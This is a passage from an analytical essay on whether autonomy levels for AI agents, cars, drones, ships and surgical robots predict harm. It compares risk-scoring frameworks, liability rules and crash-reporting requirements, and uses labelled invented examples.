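Here sₜ is the situation at step *t*, aₜ is the agent's action, and Cᵢ is the resulting harm of type *i*. The factor γ gives later harm less weight, E means the expected value, and dᵢ is the limit. Every new tool adds possible actions, and memory adds possible situations, so the agent has more ways to exceed the limit. But the limit need not change, and if developers could enforce it perfectly, an agent with 50 tools would be held to the same expected harm limit as an agent with two. How much risk autonomy adds therefore depends on how well developers can enforce the limit.

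### From levels to required controls

Several organizations have turned this view into rules for companies. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a method for scoring agents that companies build for their own use. The method uses the five autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues and rates Levels 1 and 2 as low risk, Levels 3 and 4 as medium, and Level 5 as high.

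The company then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Autonomy is one of them, so it enters the assessment twice. The others include how many people an error could affect, whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, and how sensitive its data is. The final risk tier follows these rules:

- An agent is high risk if it is at Level 5 or scores 3 on any dimension.
- It is medium risk if its highest score is 2. Being at Level 3 or 4 can also lift a borderline agent from low to medium.
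- It is low risk if it scores 1 on everything.

Liu and colleagues also calculate an average score, with 1.5 as the threshold for medium risk, but under these rules the average can never change the result. An agent can average above 1 only if it scores a 2 or a 3 on something, and that score already makes it medium or high risk.

Two invented agents illustrate the method. The first is a Level 5 agent that converts public temperature records from Fahrenheit to Celsius overnight, with nobody watching. The second is a Level 1 agent that permanently deletes customers' records from a bank's database, but only when an employee tells it to.

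| Dimension | Temperature converter, Level 5 | Record deleter, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 1 |
| Authority to act | 1 | 2 |
| Number of people an error could affect | 1 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 3 |
| Data sensitivity | 1 | 3 |
| The other seven dimensions, 1 point each | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 14 | 19 |
| Average | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| Risk tier | High | High |

The converter is high risk only because it runs unattended, while the deleter is high risk because its mistakes would be widespread, permanent and damaging. Both companies would have to consider the strictest controls, such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators.

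Under ARC, oddly, the autonomy level makes the most difference to agents that are otherwise harmless. If an employee approved every temperature conversion, the converter would drop from high risk to low. Moving the deleter up to Level 5 would not change its rating, although a bank would surely worry more about an agent that could delete records on its own initiative.

Liu and colleagues defend the method's strictness, arguing that no number of safe properties should cancel out one dangerous property and that early warnings help developers add safeguards in time. This is a reasonable way to decide which agents deserve scrutiny, but it ranks risk poorly because every agent with even one 3 ends up in the same tier.

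Liu and colleagues' own examples also show that the risk tier doesn't always rise with the autonomy level. They scored typical versions of seven kinds of agent. Decision-support tools, at Levels 1 to 2, came out high risk because some handle regulated medical or financial data. Agents that make purchases and payments, at Level 3, came out medium risk. That second result is doubtful, because they gave the payment agents a 1 for authority to act, which in their rubric is meant for agents that only read or advise. Full authority to carry out transactions scores 3, which would make these agents high risk too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

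The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has considered a similar approach. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, its chief executive, Reavis (2026), sketched six levels modeled on SAE's and suggested making controls stricter at each one. An agent that needs approval for every action might require only a business owner's permission and a yearly review. One that can act freely within set boundaries might need approval from a formal review board. At Level 4, where people mostly watch for anomalies, executives would accept the risk in writing and staff might review the agent weekly. Reavis thinks companies should not deploy Level 5 agents, which set their own goals, because adequate controls don't exist yet.

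Reavis offers this as a proposal for discussion and concedes that "autonomy alone doesn't determine risk". A Level 3 agent whose actions are minor and easy to undo is very different from one that moves money. He therefore suggests basing controls on both an agent's autonomy level and what it can do. He also wants software to enforce the boundaries, because a written rule against touching live systems does little to stop an agent that still has the password.

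If companies followed this advice well, their incident records might show no link between autonomy level and harm. Level 4 agents would have the tightest monitoring and the fastest off switches, which could cancel out the added danger, just as extra engineering can for an ASIL D hazard. Similar incident rates across levels would then show that the controls worked, and would be compatible with the view that autonomy is dangerous.

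### Testing the premises

The argument assumes that a higher level means less human control, but an agent can be at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale while its user still approves every action. People can also keep control without watching each step. For example, a company that limits an agent to a test system and a small budget has made the important decisions in advance.

The next premise is that people catch errors. In 1980, people had several warning systems to compare, but an office worker approving an agent's fortieth file change of the day may have nothing to check it against. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is usually right. Adewumi and colleagues list blind trust among their reasons for requiring oversight, but blind trust also makes oversight less effective. If a reviewer approves everything, *c* is zero, and an agent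 that asks permission is as risky as one that doesn't.

At Level 1 on the scale from Morris and colleagues, the person fully controls the task and uses AI only for routine parts of it. Lassiter and Bent report that the example risk at this level is relying on the AI too much. At Level 2, the example risks include manipulation through targeted advertising and recommendations. These harms don't require the AI to act alone, and better supervision by the user might do little to prevent them.

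People also make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent working alone makes 10 harmful errors in 10,000 tasks. A reviewer catches eight of them but introduces three new ones by changing work that was correct. The total falls from 10 to five, so the reviewer helps. If a better model makes only two harmful errors, and the reviewer catches one but still introduces three, the total rises from two to four. As systems improve, the case for human review weakens unless the reviewers improve as well.

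Supporters of full autonomy say that strong AI could compensate for human error and irrationality. Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should always keep some control. They accept that machines may be more consistent than people, whose decisions vary with mood and hunger, and that robots could take over dangerous work such as bomb disposal. Their position is strongest where a single error could be catastrophic, as with missile warnings. A human reviewer who catches only one such error in ten might still prevent an enormous loss, whereas the same reviewer checking sorted invoices might cost more than the errors do.

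Even if every premise holds, control doesn't fall by the same amount at each step. Su and colleagues say that the levels are not a linear progression, and three of the five abilities on their list first appear at Level 3. Mitchell and colleagues place the decisive change in security between the fourth and fifth levels. In ARC's mapping, risk doesn't change from Level 1 to 2 or from 3 to 4. Risk could still rise with the level, but moving from Level 2 to 3 may not add the same amount of danger as moving from 4 to 5.

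Defenders of the view can reply that a level describes potential harm when other things are equal. The hypothetical research agent from Feng and colleagues fits this claim, because only its level changes. If its user loses the chance to object, any error the user would have caught now does harm. An unattended calculator is safer than a supervised agent with access to a bank's records, but this doesn't refute the claim, because the two systems differ in almost every other way as well.

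This reply is sound wherever human review prevents more harm than it causes, and researchers could test it by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without human approval. It is much less useful for predicting which of two real systems is more dangerous, because companies choose the autonomy level with the stakes in mind. In one arrangement Reavis describes, an agent approves expenses of up to $1,000 by itself and passes larger ones to a person. Every wrongly approved expense above $1,000 would then have been approved by a person, even if that person had stopped many more.

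## The view that levels assign roles, not danger

Designers of autonomy scales usually claim less for them than readers do. In the designers' view, a level records who is supposed to do which job, and the danger of the job is a separate question.

SAE International's first guiding principle for J3016 was that the standard should be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", meaning it should define what each kind of feature does without setting requirements. A role is what the design expects of a person or system, so a driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. SAE also warns against calling a feature "unsafe" on the grounds that its reliance on a remote person makes it Level 3 instead of Level 4.

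In its standard, SAE calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are labels rather than ranks. According to SAE, the sequence from 0 to 5 implies no order of merit, technical sophistication or deployment, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3 or Level 2. SAE also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5, because they would blur the division of duties between person and machine.

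The levels rank features by how much of the driving the system does, so calling them nominal is a slight overstatement. The system takes on more at each step from Level 0 to Level 4, and SAE itself mentions a "step-wise progression" in describing how it adapted the earlier German levels. SAE has a stronger case when it denies that the levels also rank features by quality.

Nominal categories, which have no order, can still predict harm. Knowing whether someone is riding a motorcycle or a bus, for example, helps predict their chance of dying in a crash. The variance calculation described earlier works just as well for such categories. SAE's disclaimer therefore means that the definitions alone don't make Level 4 safer or more dangerous than Level 2. Finding out whether the two crash at different rates requires crash records.

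SAE also intends lawmakers to use the levels. One stated purpose of J3016 is "answering questions of scope" in laws, policies, regulations and standards, which means settling whom or what a rule covers. A rule that drivers must watch the road makes sense at Level 2 but would be pointless for a passenger in a Level 4 taxi. A legislature might also require a special permit for every feature from Level 3 up because someone must be answerable when nobody is driving. That reason still concerns roles. If the legislature instead assumes that Level 3 features are more dangerous than Level 2 features, it needs other evidence, because J3016 contains none.

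### Autonomy, agency and capability

Feng and colleagues take a similar position on AI agents, since a developer can change an agent's autonomy without changing its capability or agency:

| Property | What it describes | How a developer could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How well the agent performs on tasks | Use a stronger or weaker model |
| Agency | What the agent can do through its tools | Add or remove a tool |
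| Autonomy | How far the agent works without its user | Add or remove points where the user must act |

The formula from the previous section, *e* × (1 − *c*) × *s*, helps show why the distinction matters. Roughly, capability affects *e*, the chance of an error; autonomy affects *c*, the share of errors that a person catches; and agency affects *s*, the harm from an uncaught error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their unattended agent with only a calculator and a supervised agent with many tools both make an error in one action out of 1,000. Nobody checks the calculator agent, but its errors cost only $1 each, so the expected loss is a tenth of a cent per action. The other agent can move money, and an uncaught error costs $100,000. Even if its user catches 90% of the errors, the expected loss is $10 per action, or 10,000 times as much.

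*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) builds on this work with separate five-level scales for autonomy and agency, and treats reversibility as part of agency. A person's approval determines whether an agent deletes a file, but it doesn't make the deletion easier to undo.

Feng and colleagues note that more autonomous agents give attackers more ways in, and that at Level 5 simple errors can build up over many steps because no user intervenes. They say the risks of Level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. But they argue that developers can take these dangers into account when choosing the level, whatever the agent is capable of.

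Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when someone has to measure it. Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. As an alternative, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a chosen threshold, a user gives approvals, then advice, then more direct help, until the agent reaches the threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its level. But a stronger model would need less help, and so would the same model on easier tasks. A level measured this way would therefore partly reflect capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

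### Can an autonomy certificate stay neutral about risk?

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. If the developer later gave the agent a tool for editing a database, the certificate would need renewing.

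One use that Feng and colleagues suggest for the levels is risk assessment. For agents at Levels 4 and 5, evaluators might focus on long-term planning, and for agents at Levels 2 and 3, on the component that decides when to consult the user. The level helps evaluators decide what to test without implying what they will find. Feng and colleagues also warn against assuming that a higher level means more danger. They judge the risks to be similar for a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a Level 4 agent that can earn it after a simple approval from its user.

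They also suggest that developers could include an autonomy case in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Evidence that an agent operates at Level 3, for example, might support the claim that it is safe for some high-stakes work because it will consult its user before acting. This argument works only if the user notices a bad plan and objects, which tests of the agent's behavior can't establish. A certificate can be neutral as a record of how an agent behaves, but not when a developer offers it as evidence of safety, because the developer is then also making a claim about the people using the agent.

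### Liability follows control

Roles matter most directly when something has gone wrong and a court has to decide who pays. Soder, Smakman, Dunlop and Sussman propose five levels for AI agents in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface. They borrow from the UK's law on automated vehicles and argue that responsibility should move from users to developers as users lose control.

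The brief gives two versions of where responsibility shifts from users to developers. In its summary, users are largely responsible at Levels 1 and 2, responsibility begins to shift at Levels 3 and 4, and developers bear more of it at Level 5. In the main text, users are responsible up to Level 3, and the shift comes at Levels 4 and 5. This difference could matter in a lawsuit against the user of a Level 3 agent.

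The reasoning comes from negligence law, under which people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Reasonable care depends on what they could have foreseen and prevented. Suppose two shopping agents each place 10 equally costly wrong orders in every 100,000. The first shows each order to its user, who confirms it by pressing a button, and the second buys without asking. The risk is the same, but the first user had 10 chances to stop a wrong order and the second had none. A court could reasonably hold the first user partly responsible, and hold the developer responsible in the second case. The liability rule can therefore be right even if levels do not predict harm.

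SAE's role definitions are well suited to assigning responsibility. A Level 1 driver who stops paying attention is still the driver under these definitions, which helps a court decide whose duty it was to watch the road, though it doesn't help predict crashes.

Danger does matter for strict liability, under which someone pays for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. The law usually reserves it for abnormally dangerous activities. Interface considers agents at Levels 1 to 3 unlikely to be dangerous enough. Level 4 agents might be, depending on safeguards such as user approval for transactions, and so might Level 5 agents, which have very open-ended access and little human oversight. The level is a sign of risk here, partly because Interface's levels also rise with the range of tasks an agent can do and its access to outside systems, which Feng and colleagues would count as agency.

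Applied mechanically, the principle that less control means less liability would also encourage carelessness, because people could deploy a Level 5 agent believing that the developer would pay for any damage. Interface therefore wants users to keep a duty to choose and deploy agents with care. It also expects that a higher standard of care at Level 5 would lead some developers to build Level 3 or 4 agents with approval steps instead. A liability rule could then change which agents exist at each level and, as a result, the incident rates.

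### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues, who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, describe a framework for the company's agents in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). They rate each agent on two scales, one for what it is able to do (C1 to C5) and one for what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5). A C3 agent can plan and use tools to complete a task that a person defines, and a C4 agent can work out the tasks from a goal. An A2 agent may only advise, an A3 agent may act under supervision, and an A4 agent may pursue a goal within fixed limits without approval for each action.

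An agent's capability limits its permitted level, so a C4 agent can be permitted A4 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application.

The company has deployed two systems one level below their ceilings:

- The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable of C4 work, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data that depends on the results.
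- The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 reports a year from oil and gas fields. It is capable of C3 work but runs at A2, so it only advises. Nobody can check its answers against an independent record, and a piece of equipment of the wrong size is there to stay once it is down a well.

The system with the higher permitted level has the safer job, because staff can compare its output with the original data and reverse its repairs. Zheng and colleagues give no incident counts for either system, so the example shows how the company reasons but not whether its judgments were right.

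Zheng and colleagues also say that failures become harder to contain as the permitted level rises. This may seem to conflict with giving the higher level to the safer use, but the two are compatible, as these invented figures for expected harm per year show:

| | At A2 | At A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing data | 1 | 3 |
| Advising on wells | 20 | 60 |

If the company accepts no more than 25 units of harm from any system, it will run the data system at A3 and the well system at A2. Moving up a level triples the harm in both uses, but the company's records will show 3 units of harm at A3 and 20 at A2. Someone who looked only at those records might conclude that more autonomy makes agents safer.

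A similar proposal for robots, *ARC* (2026), points out that a robot able to work autonomously in a warehouse doesn't automatically have permission to do so in a care home. (It is unrelated to the agent-scoring method with the same acronym.) To qualify for a higher level, a robot would need more supervised hours and a lower rate of human intervention. Only robots that had already performed well could reach a high permitted level, which is another reason such a level would go with a good safety record.

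### The numbers still look like a ranking

The main objection to the role view is that people read ascending numbers as a ranking, whatever the official text says. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, find that SAE formally defines its levels as nominal categories but that people widely use them as an ordinal scale. For example, some manufacturers sell "Level 2+" systems. The plus sign suggests that these are close to Level 3, but they are still Level 2, so the driver must supervise throughout. The study used a workshop with seven experts and a selection of advertisements, articles and owners' manuals, so it can't show how common the misreading is.

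Even sources that try to explain the levels encourage readers to treat them as a ranking. PAVE's *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* tells the public that higher SAE numbers indicate more capable technology, although SAE denies that the numbers rank sophistication. In SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019), an SAE standards official offers a new chart to explain how the features at each level relate to consumers' "increased safety and convenience".

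A survey of 2,582 licensed US drivers suggests that the public expects higher levels of driving automation to prevent more crashes but also worries more about malfunctions at those levels. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Users' Understanding of Automated Vehicles and Perception to Improve Traffic Safety* (2019) reports the drivers' answers from 2018, given after they watched a three-minute video about the SAE levels. Only 21% rated Level 2 as very or extremely effective at preventing crashes caused by drowsy driving, compared with 60% for Level 5. The share with serious concern about malfunctions also rose, from 61% at Level 2 to 75% at Level 5. Because the video explained what the car does at each level, the answers may reflect those descriptions more than the level numbers.

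Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, replied to such criticism in a 2021 interview with SAE International. She said J3016 is an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public". It is also a convention, so the committee could have set the boundaries between levels differently. Without it, though, people would lack the vocabulary to argue about automation. She insisted there is no such thing as Level 2-Plus. Marketing people will "play games with names", she said, but engineers know the difference, and a company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would risk serious liability and exposure by its competitors.

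This is a good defense of the levels as a tool for engineers. It works less well for the public, and SAE's guiding principles call for J3016 to be useful in "media, and public discourse" too. The statement that the levels are nominal appears on page 36 of a 41-page document, where few car buyers will find it. Kim and colleagues prefer names such as "assisted driving" to numbers, but they concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise. Names might not remove the ranking, since most people would probably still guess that "full automation" is more advanced than "partial automation".

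## The view that risk needs a scale of its own

Other critics argue that the levels leave out most of what makes a machine dangerous and steer engineers toward the wrong goal, and that better names would not fix this. Some want to replace the levels, while others want to add a separate measure of risk.

Kim and colleagues summarize a common complaint that the driving levels suggest automation grows in a straight line, takes over human tasks directly, and that more of it is better. The complaint assumes that people aim for whatever a scale counts. If a city built a barrier between a shuttle's lane and a bike path, the barrier might prevent more injuries than better software would, but the shuttle would still be at Level 4, and a company that reports its progress in levels would get no credit for the change.

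Defenders can reply that the barrier belongs in the ODD, which SAE International already expects alongside the level. That answers the charge that SAE ignores conditions, but an ODD only lists them, so it would include the barrier without showing how much safer the barrier makes the shuttle.

### The Pentagon's advisers on designing by levels

The US military heard a similar objection two years before SAE published its levels. The Defense Science Board, a panel of advisers to the Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" funded by the Department of Defense. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), advised the department to abandon the levels.

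The board assumed that one machine does several jobs at once, and that people and the machine divide the work differently for each. A drone might follow its route unaided while one person interprets the video and another decides where to send it next. The division can also change between takeoff, patrol and landing, so no single autonomy level describes the whole mission.

Sheridan's levels describe how people and computers share work at a given moment, but the board also thought that planners had misread them as a list of milestones. Engineers then automated one function after another and neglected the displays and tools that operators needed. When conditions changed, the military had to add people to fill the gaps. Planners had expected drones to fly about 20 reconnaissance orbits, but demand grew to 85, around the clock. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air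 patrol.

The board proposed that designers examine three things instead of using a number: which mental tasks the vehicle operator, the team leader and the mission commander each handle; how the division of work changes during a mission; and what trade-offs the automation makes. For example, a fast planning program might save computing time but keep following a plan that no longer fits the situation.

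SAE's rules partly address this, because a level applies only to the feature in use. This works for cars because steering, braking and watching the road are parts of a single task. It would work less well for a drone crew, whose members do different jobs at the same time.

The Defense Science Board was also less worried about danger than most critics are, and believed that the military used autonomy too little. Its advice is good evidence that a single level is a poor design target, but the Board gave no accident rates by level and did not test whether levels predict harm.

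### Do the levels cause crashes?

A harsher charge appears in *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM* by researchers who study how people work with automation in aviation and the military. It opens with the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention. The researchers argue that this kind of crash was foreseeable:

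1. At Level 2, the car takes over steering and speed, and the driver gets the tasks that are left, mainly watching for trouble and stepping in.
2. Engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a machine well for long periods.
3. Some drivers will therefore fail to step in, however clearly the manual tells them to.
4. A court can hold a designer liable for leaving out a precaution if scientists already knew that its absence was linked to such accidents.

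They conclude that the vehicle designs and the deaths are both symptoms of a failed framework. Because the levels define only who does what, they make the tasks left to the driver look like a workable job.

SAE's best defense is that J3016 only describes roles. It does not require a company to sell a Level 2 car or prevent it from adding a camera that checks where the driver is looking. To show that the framework caused Huang's crash, critics would need evidence that Tesla would have built Autopilot differently without J3016. The article provides no such evidence, and it lists six fatal crashes without giving mileage or a comparison group.

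Its argument about design is stronger, because a standard can define a role clearly even if few people can perform it. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this point in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) without blaming the standard for crashes. He argues that a car that does only what J3016 requires at Level 2 is unlikely to be safe, and that it also needs effective driver monitoring, which SAE treats as useful but optional.

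### The gap in Level 3

A more specific problem is that the definition of Level 3 relies on the person to respond to a request to intervene, and does not require the car to do anything safe if that person is asleep or absorbed in a film.

Two car designs can both be Level 3 and still differ in risk because of what happens when a driver misses a request to take over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet makes 1,000 requests and drivers miss 50. If the system switches off after ten seconds whether or not anyone has taken the wheel, and one in five of the cars left without a driver crashes, there are 10 crashes. If the system instead keeps control and stops in its lane, and one in 50 of the stopped cars is hit, there is one crash. The second design is safer whenever drivers miss some requests and a controlled stop is less dangerous than a car that nobody is driving.

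SAE anticipates that a driver may miss the request to take over. Its standard mentions a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on, and treats it as separate from the fallback that defines Level 4. A manufacturer may therefore add such a strategy without changing the car's level. But SAE's levels don't cover these strategies, so a buyer or regulator who knows only that a car is Level 3 can't tell whether it has one.

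According to Koopman, the safer design would need a car that detects every failure that affects driving, can always stop in its lane, and operates only where such a stop is acceptably safe, as in a slow traffic jam. Alternatively, the manufacturer could build a system that always reaches a minimal risk condition by itself, which would make it Level 4. Even a Level 4 system might pull over every kilometer and wait for a driver, or it might carry passengers all day without a failure.

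### Koopman's modes

In the Streetsblog SF opinion piece *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), Koopman also calls the levels "hopeless for general public education" and reports that he regularly meets engineers, journalists and regulators who misunderstand them. The carmakers' trade group, Auto Innovators (2022), wrote to SAE about "persistent confusion" among consumers and policymakers over the difference between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car was on sale in Europe at the time.

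In *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, Koopman (2021) proposes five modes based on what the person must do. He means them for public discussion and would let engineers keep using the autonomy levels.

| Mode | The person's job | Who is responsible for safe driving | Who is responsible for other safety, such as seat belts | Approximate SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drive | Person | Person | 1 and part of 2 |
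| Supervised | Watch the road and take over instantly | Person | Person | 2 and 3 |
| Automated | Ignore the driving but look after passengers and cargo | Vehicle | Person | 4 and 5 |
| Autonomous | None | Vehicle | Vehicle | 4 and 5, plus duties outside J3016 |
| Road testing | Supervise immature technology, with special training | Trained safety driver | Trained safety driver | No separate level |

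A feature that steers and controls speed on the highway while the driver watches is Level 2 on SAE's scale and Supervised on Koopman's. If the manufacturer then updates it so the car can also turn at intersections, the feature remains Level 2 as long as the driver must still supervise. Koopman would probably move it to Road testing, because he thinks an ordinary driver cannot safely supervise turns at intersections. A driver may not realize that the car is about to pull out in front of oncoming traffic until it has started to move.

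A feature relabeled as road testing would need a trained safety driver, and the testing organization would be responsible for safety. The manufacturer could therefore no longer give the feature to ordinary customers and rely on them to catch its mistakes. Koopman's later proposal, *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), is a compromise that keeps SAE's numbers. Features that can turn at intersections or take highway ramps would become "Level 2+", and regulators would treat them like Level 3. His main example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving.

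Koopman's modes also divide some Level 4 vehicles. A low-speed shuttle with a conductor who looks after the passengers is Automated, while an empty robotaxi is Autonomous. But the modes mostly describe roles. Without a conductor, the airport shuttle behind its barriers is in the same mode as a robotaxi among cyclists. Only the boundary between Supervised and Road testing depends on a judgment about danger.

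SAE itself advises against the word "autonomous" because some people use it only for Level 5, others use it for every level, and some state laws use it for Level 3 and above. New names may not help drivers much. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* surveyed consumers about a different set of plain-language categories and found mixed benefits compared with SAE's. People best understood the two extremes of both sets, so the paper suggested just two categories, "driving" and "riding".

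Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* keeps the levels for features and adds types of trip. It separates trips on which a person must drive when prompted "to maintain safety" from those on which the person must drive only to reach the destination. Missing a prompt could cause a crash on the first kind of trip but should only leave the passenger stranded on the second. The trip types therefore describe risk more closely than the words "conditional" and "high" do.

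### Drones and aircraft

Aviation regulators have built a risk scale that hardly depends on autonomy. Many of them assess drone flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. SORA rates the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, then combines the two ratings into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI. At higher levels, the operator must meet stricter safety requirements and provide better evidence of compliance.

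A delivery drone illustrates how version 2.0 of the method (2019) works. The drone is less than a meter wide and flies low in uncontrolled airspace, beyond its pilot's sight. Its operator has a tested emergency plan.

| | Over farmland | Over a town |
|---|---|---|
| Ground risk class | 3 | 5 |
| Air risk class, from a (lowest) to d | b | c |
| SAIL | II | IV |

The operator might add a parachute to soften a fall over the town. With good enough evidence that it works, the ground risk class drops from 5 to 4. The SAIL stays at IV, because an air risk of c requires at least SAIL IV however low the ground risk is. If the operator also shows that the route avoids places where crewed aircraft fly, the air risk drops to b and the SAIL to III, though lowering the air risk alone would have left the SAIL at IV.

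Replacing the remote pilot with software would not change either risk class if the drone, route and altitude stayed the same. However, flying within the pilot's sight lowers the ground risk class in most settings, and some of the safety requirements deal with human error. The SAIL is assigned to each flight, so the same drone can need SAIL II for one flight and SAIL IV for another. JARUS has since revised the method to use population densities, but the method still rates ground and air risk separately.

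The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rates AI in aviation on two scales. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning has three AI levels: assistance to people at Level 1, teamwork between people and AI at Level 2, and advanced automation at Level 3. The required assurance level depends separately on how serious a failure would be. EASA uses both ratings to decide which safety objectives apply. An advisory tool whose errors could contribute to a fatal accident might therefore need stricter assurance than a more autonomous system whose failure would only delay a flight.

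### Ships and surgical robots

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, began by defining four degrees of autonomy for a review of its rules: a crewed ship with some automation, a remotely controlled ship with crew aboard, a remotely controlled ship without crew, and a fully autonomous ship. It adopted a safety code for such ships in May 2026. The code takes effect on July 1, 2026, according to IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)*.

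Accounts differ on how much the code still uses the four degrees. The shipping news site gCaptain reports that the code covers all four and applies for now to cargo ships. The definition quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first-ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) has no numbers and covers any ship that can operate independently of people "to a varying degree". But the safety goal does not depend on the degree. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), remotely controlled and autonomous ships must both be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be. An owner who removes the crew may need more evidence to meet that goal.

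Dropping numbered levels does not end arguments about autonomy. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* describes a tension in the proposed text, which defined autonomous ships as performing at least some functions without human intervention but also required human oversight and control.

In surgery, some researchers argue the reverse, that devices already classed by risk also need an autonomy scale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places medical devices in three risk classes. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, argue that regulation has not kept pace with what the robots can do. They rated the 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023 on a five-level scale. As *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports, 86% (42 robots)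 were at Level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement, and 6% (three robots) were at Level 3, where the robot performs a task under supervision.

These counts can't show whether more autonomous robots fall into higher risk classes. Clearance is mainly for Class II, the FDA's moderate-risk class, while most Class III devices need a stricter approval. Nearly all cleared robots will therefore be in the same class, whatever their autonomy. The review does show that robots in the same risk class can differ in a way that matters to surgeons, since one that copies the surgeon's hand movements and one that does part of the operation itself can both be Class II.

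Autonomy ratings in surgery also depend on who assigns them. *Surgery 4.0* places robots that mill bone for an implant at Level 4, because they follow a programmed sequence after the surgeon approves the plan. On Lee and colleagues' scale, Level 4 means carrying out complete procedures with minimal human intervention, so a robot that mills one cavity while a surgeon supervises sounds closer to Level 3.

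### The price of a second scale

A separate risk scale is harder to use than a single level. SAE classifies a driving feature with five questions, and the answers stay the same wherever the car goes, but a drone operator has to reassess the risk when the route changes. Six autonomy levels and six risk levels also make 36 combinations, too many to teach car buyers. Kim and colleagues suggest two layers, with detailed categories for experts and a few plainly named modes for everyone else. They compare this to biology, where most people can call a small cat *Felis* while specialists distinguish the species.

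Risk scales also need more judgment than autonomy levels. Two assessors can agree that nobody is steering a drone but disagree about how many people it might hit if it fell, or whether its parachute would open. Separating risk from autonomy helps only if the new scale measures risk well. As the ARC method for AI agents showed, a badly designed risk scale can put a temperature converter in the same tier as a tool that deletes bank records.

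There is little evidence that separate scales predict harm better than autonomy levels do. The Defense Science Board, *Unsafe At Any Level* and Koopman argue from design principles and individual failures, and the consumer surveys measured understanding rather than crashes. SORA includes factors that affect harm, such as the number of people below, so it is a more promising predictor than a level that ignores them. Regulators could test this by comparing incidents per flight hour across SAILs.

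The results of such a test would need careful interpretation because, as with an ASIL, good safety work could make accidents equally rare at SAIL II and SAIL IV. Investigators would also have to count failures that the safeguards caught, such as lost radio links and parachute openings, and estimate the harm each would have caused without them. Comparing those estimates with both the SAIL and the drone's autonomy level would show which better tracked the danger.

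## Driving: crash records by level

Driving is the best field for testing whether levels track risk. US companies have had to report crashes of automated cars to the federal government since 2021, and one of them, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive. But the government sets different reporting rules for different levels, and most companies don't publish their mileage. Both problems greatly limit the comparisons that can be made from the thousands of reported crashes.

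### What companies have to report

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021, mainly to find out quickly about possible defects. The order covers crashes on public roads in which a Level 2 feature or an ADS was on at any time from 30 seconds before impact onward. If a driver turns off a Level 2 feature and hits a barrier 20 seconds later, the crash is still included in the Level 2 data.

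The agency has amended the order three times. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on June 16, 2025, with these thresholds:

| What happened in the crash | Level 2 | ADS (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to a hospital for treatment | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
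| An airbag deployed | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage probably exceeded $1,000 | No report | Report the next month |
| There was less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report the next month |

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* sets stricter reporting criteria for automated driving systems (ADS) "to account for the higher level of automation". The level therefore helps determine which crashes enter the records, so crash severity can't be compared directly across levels.

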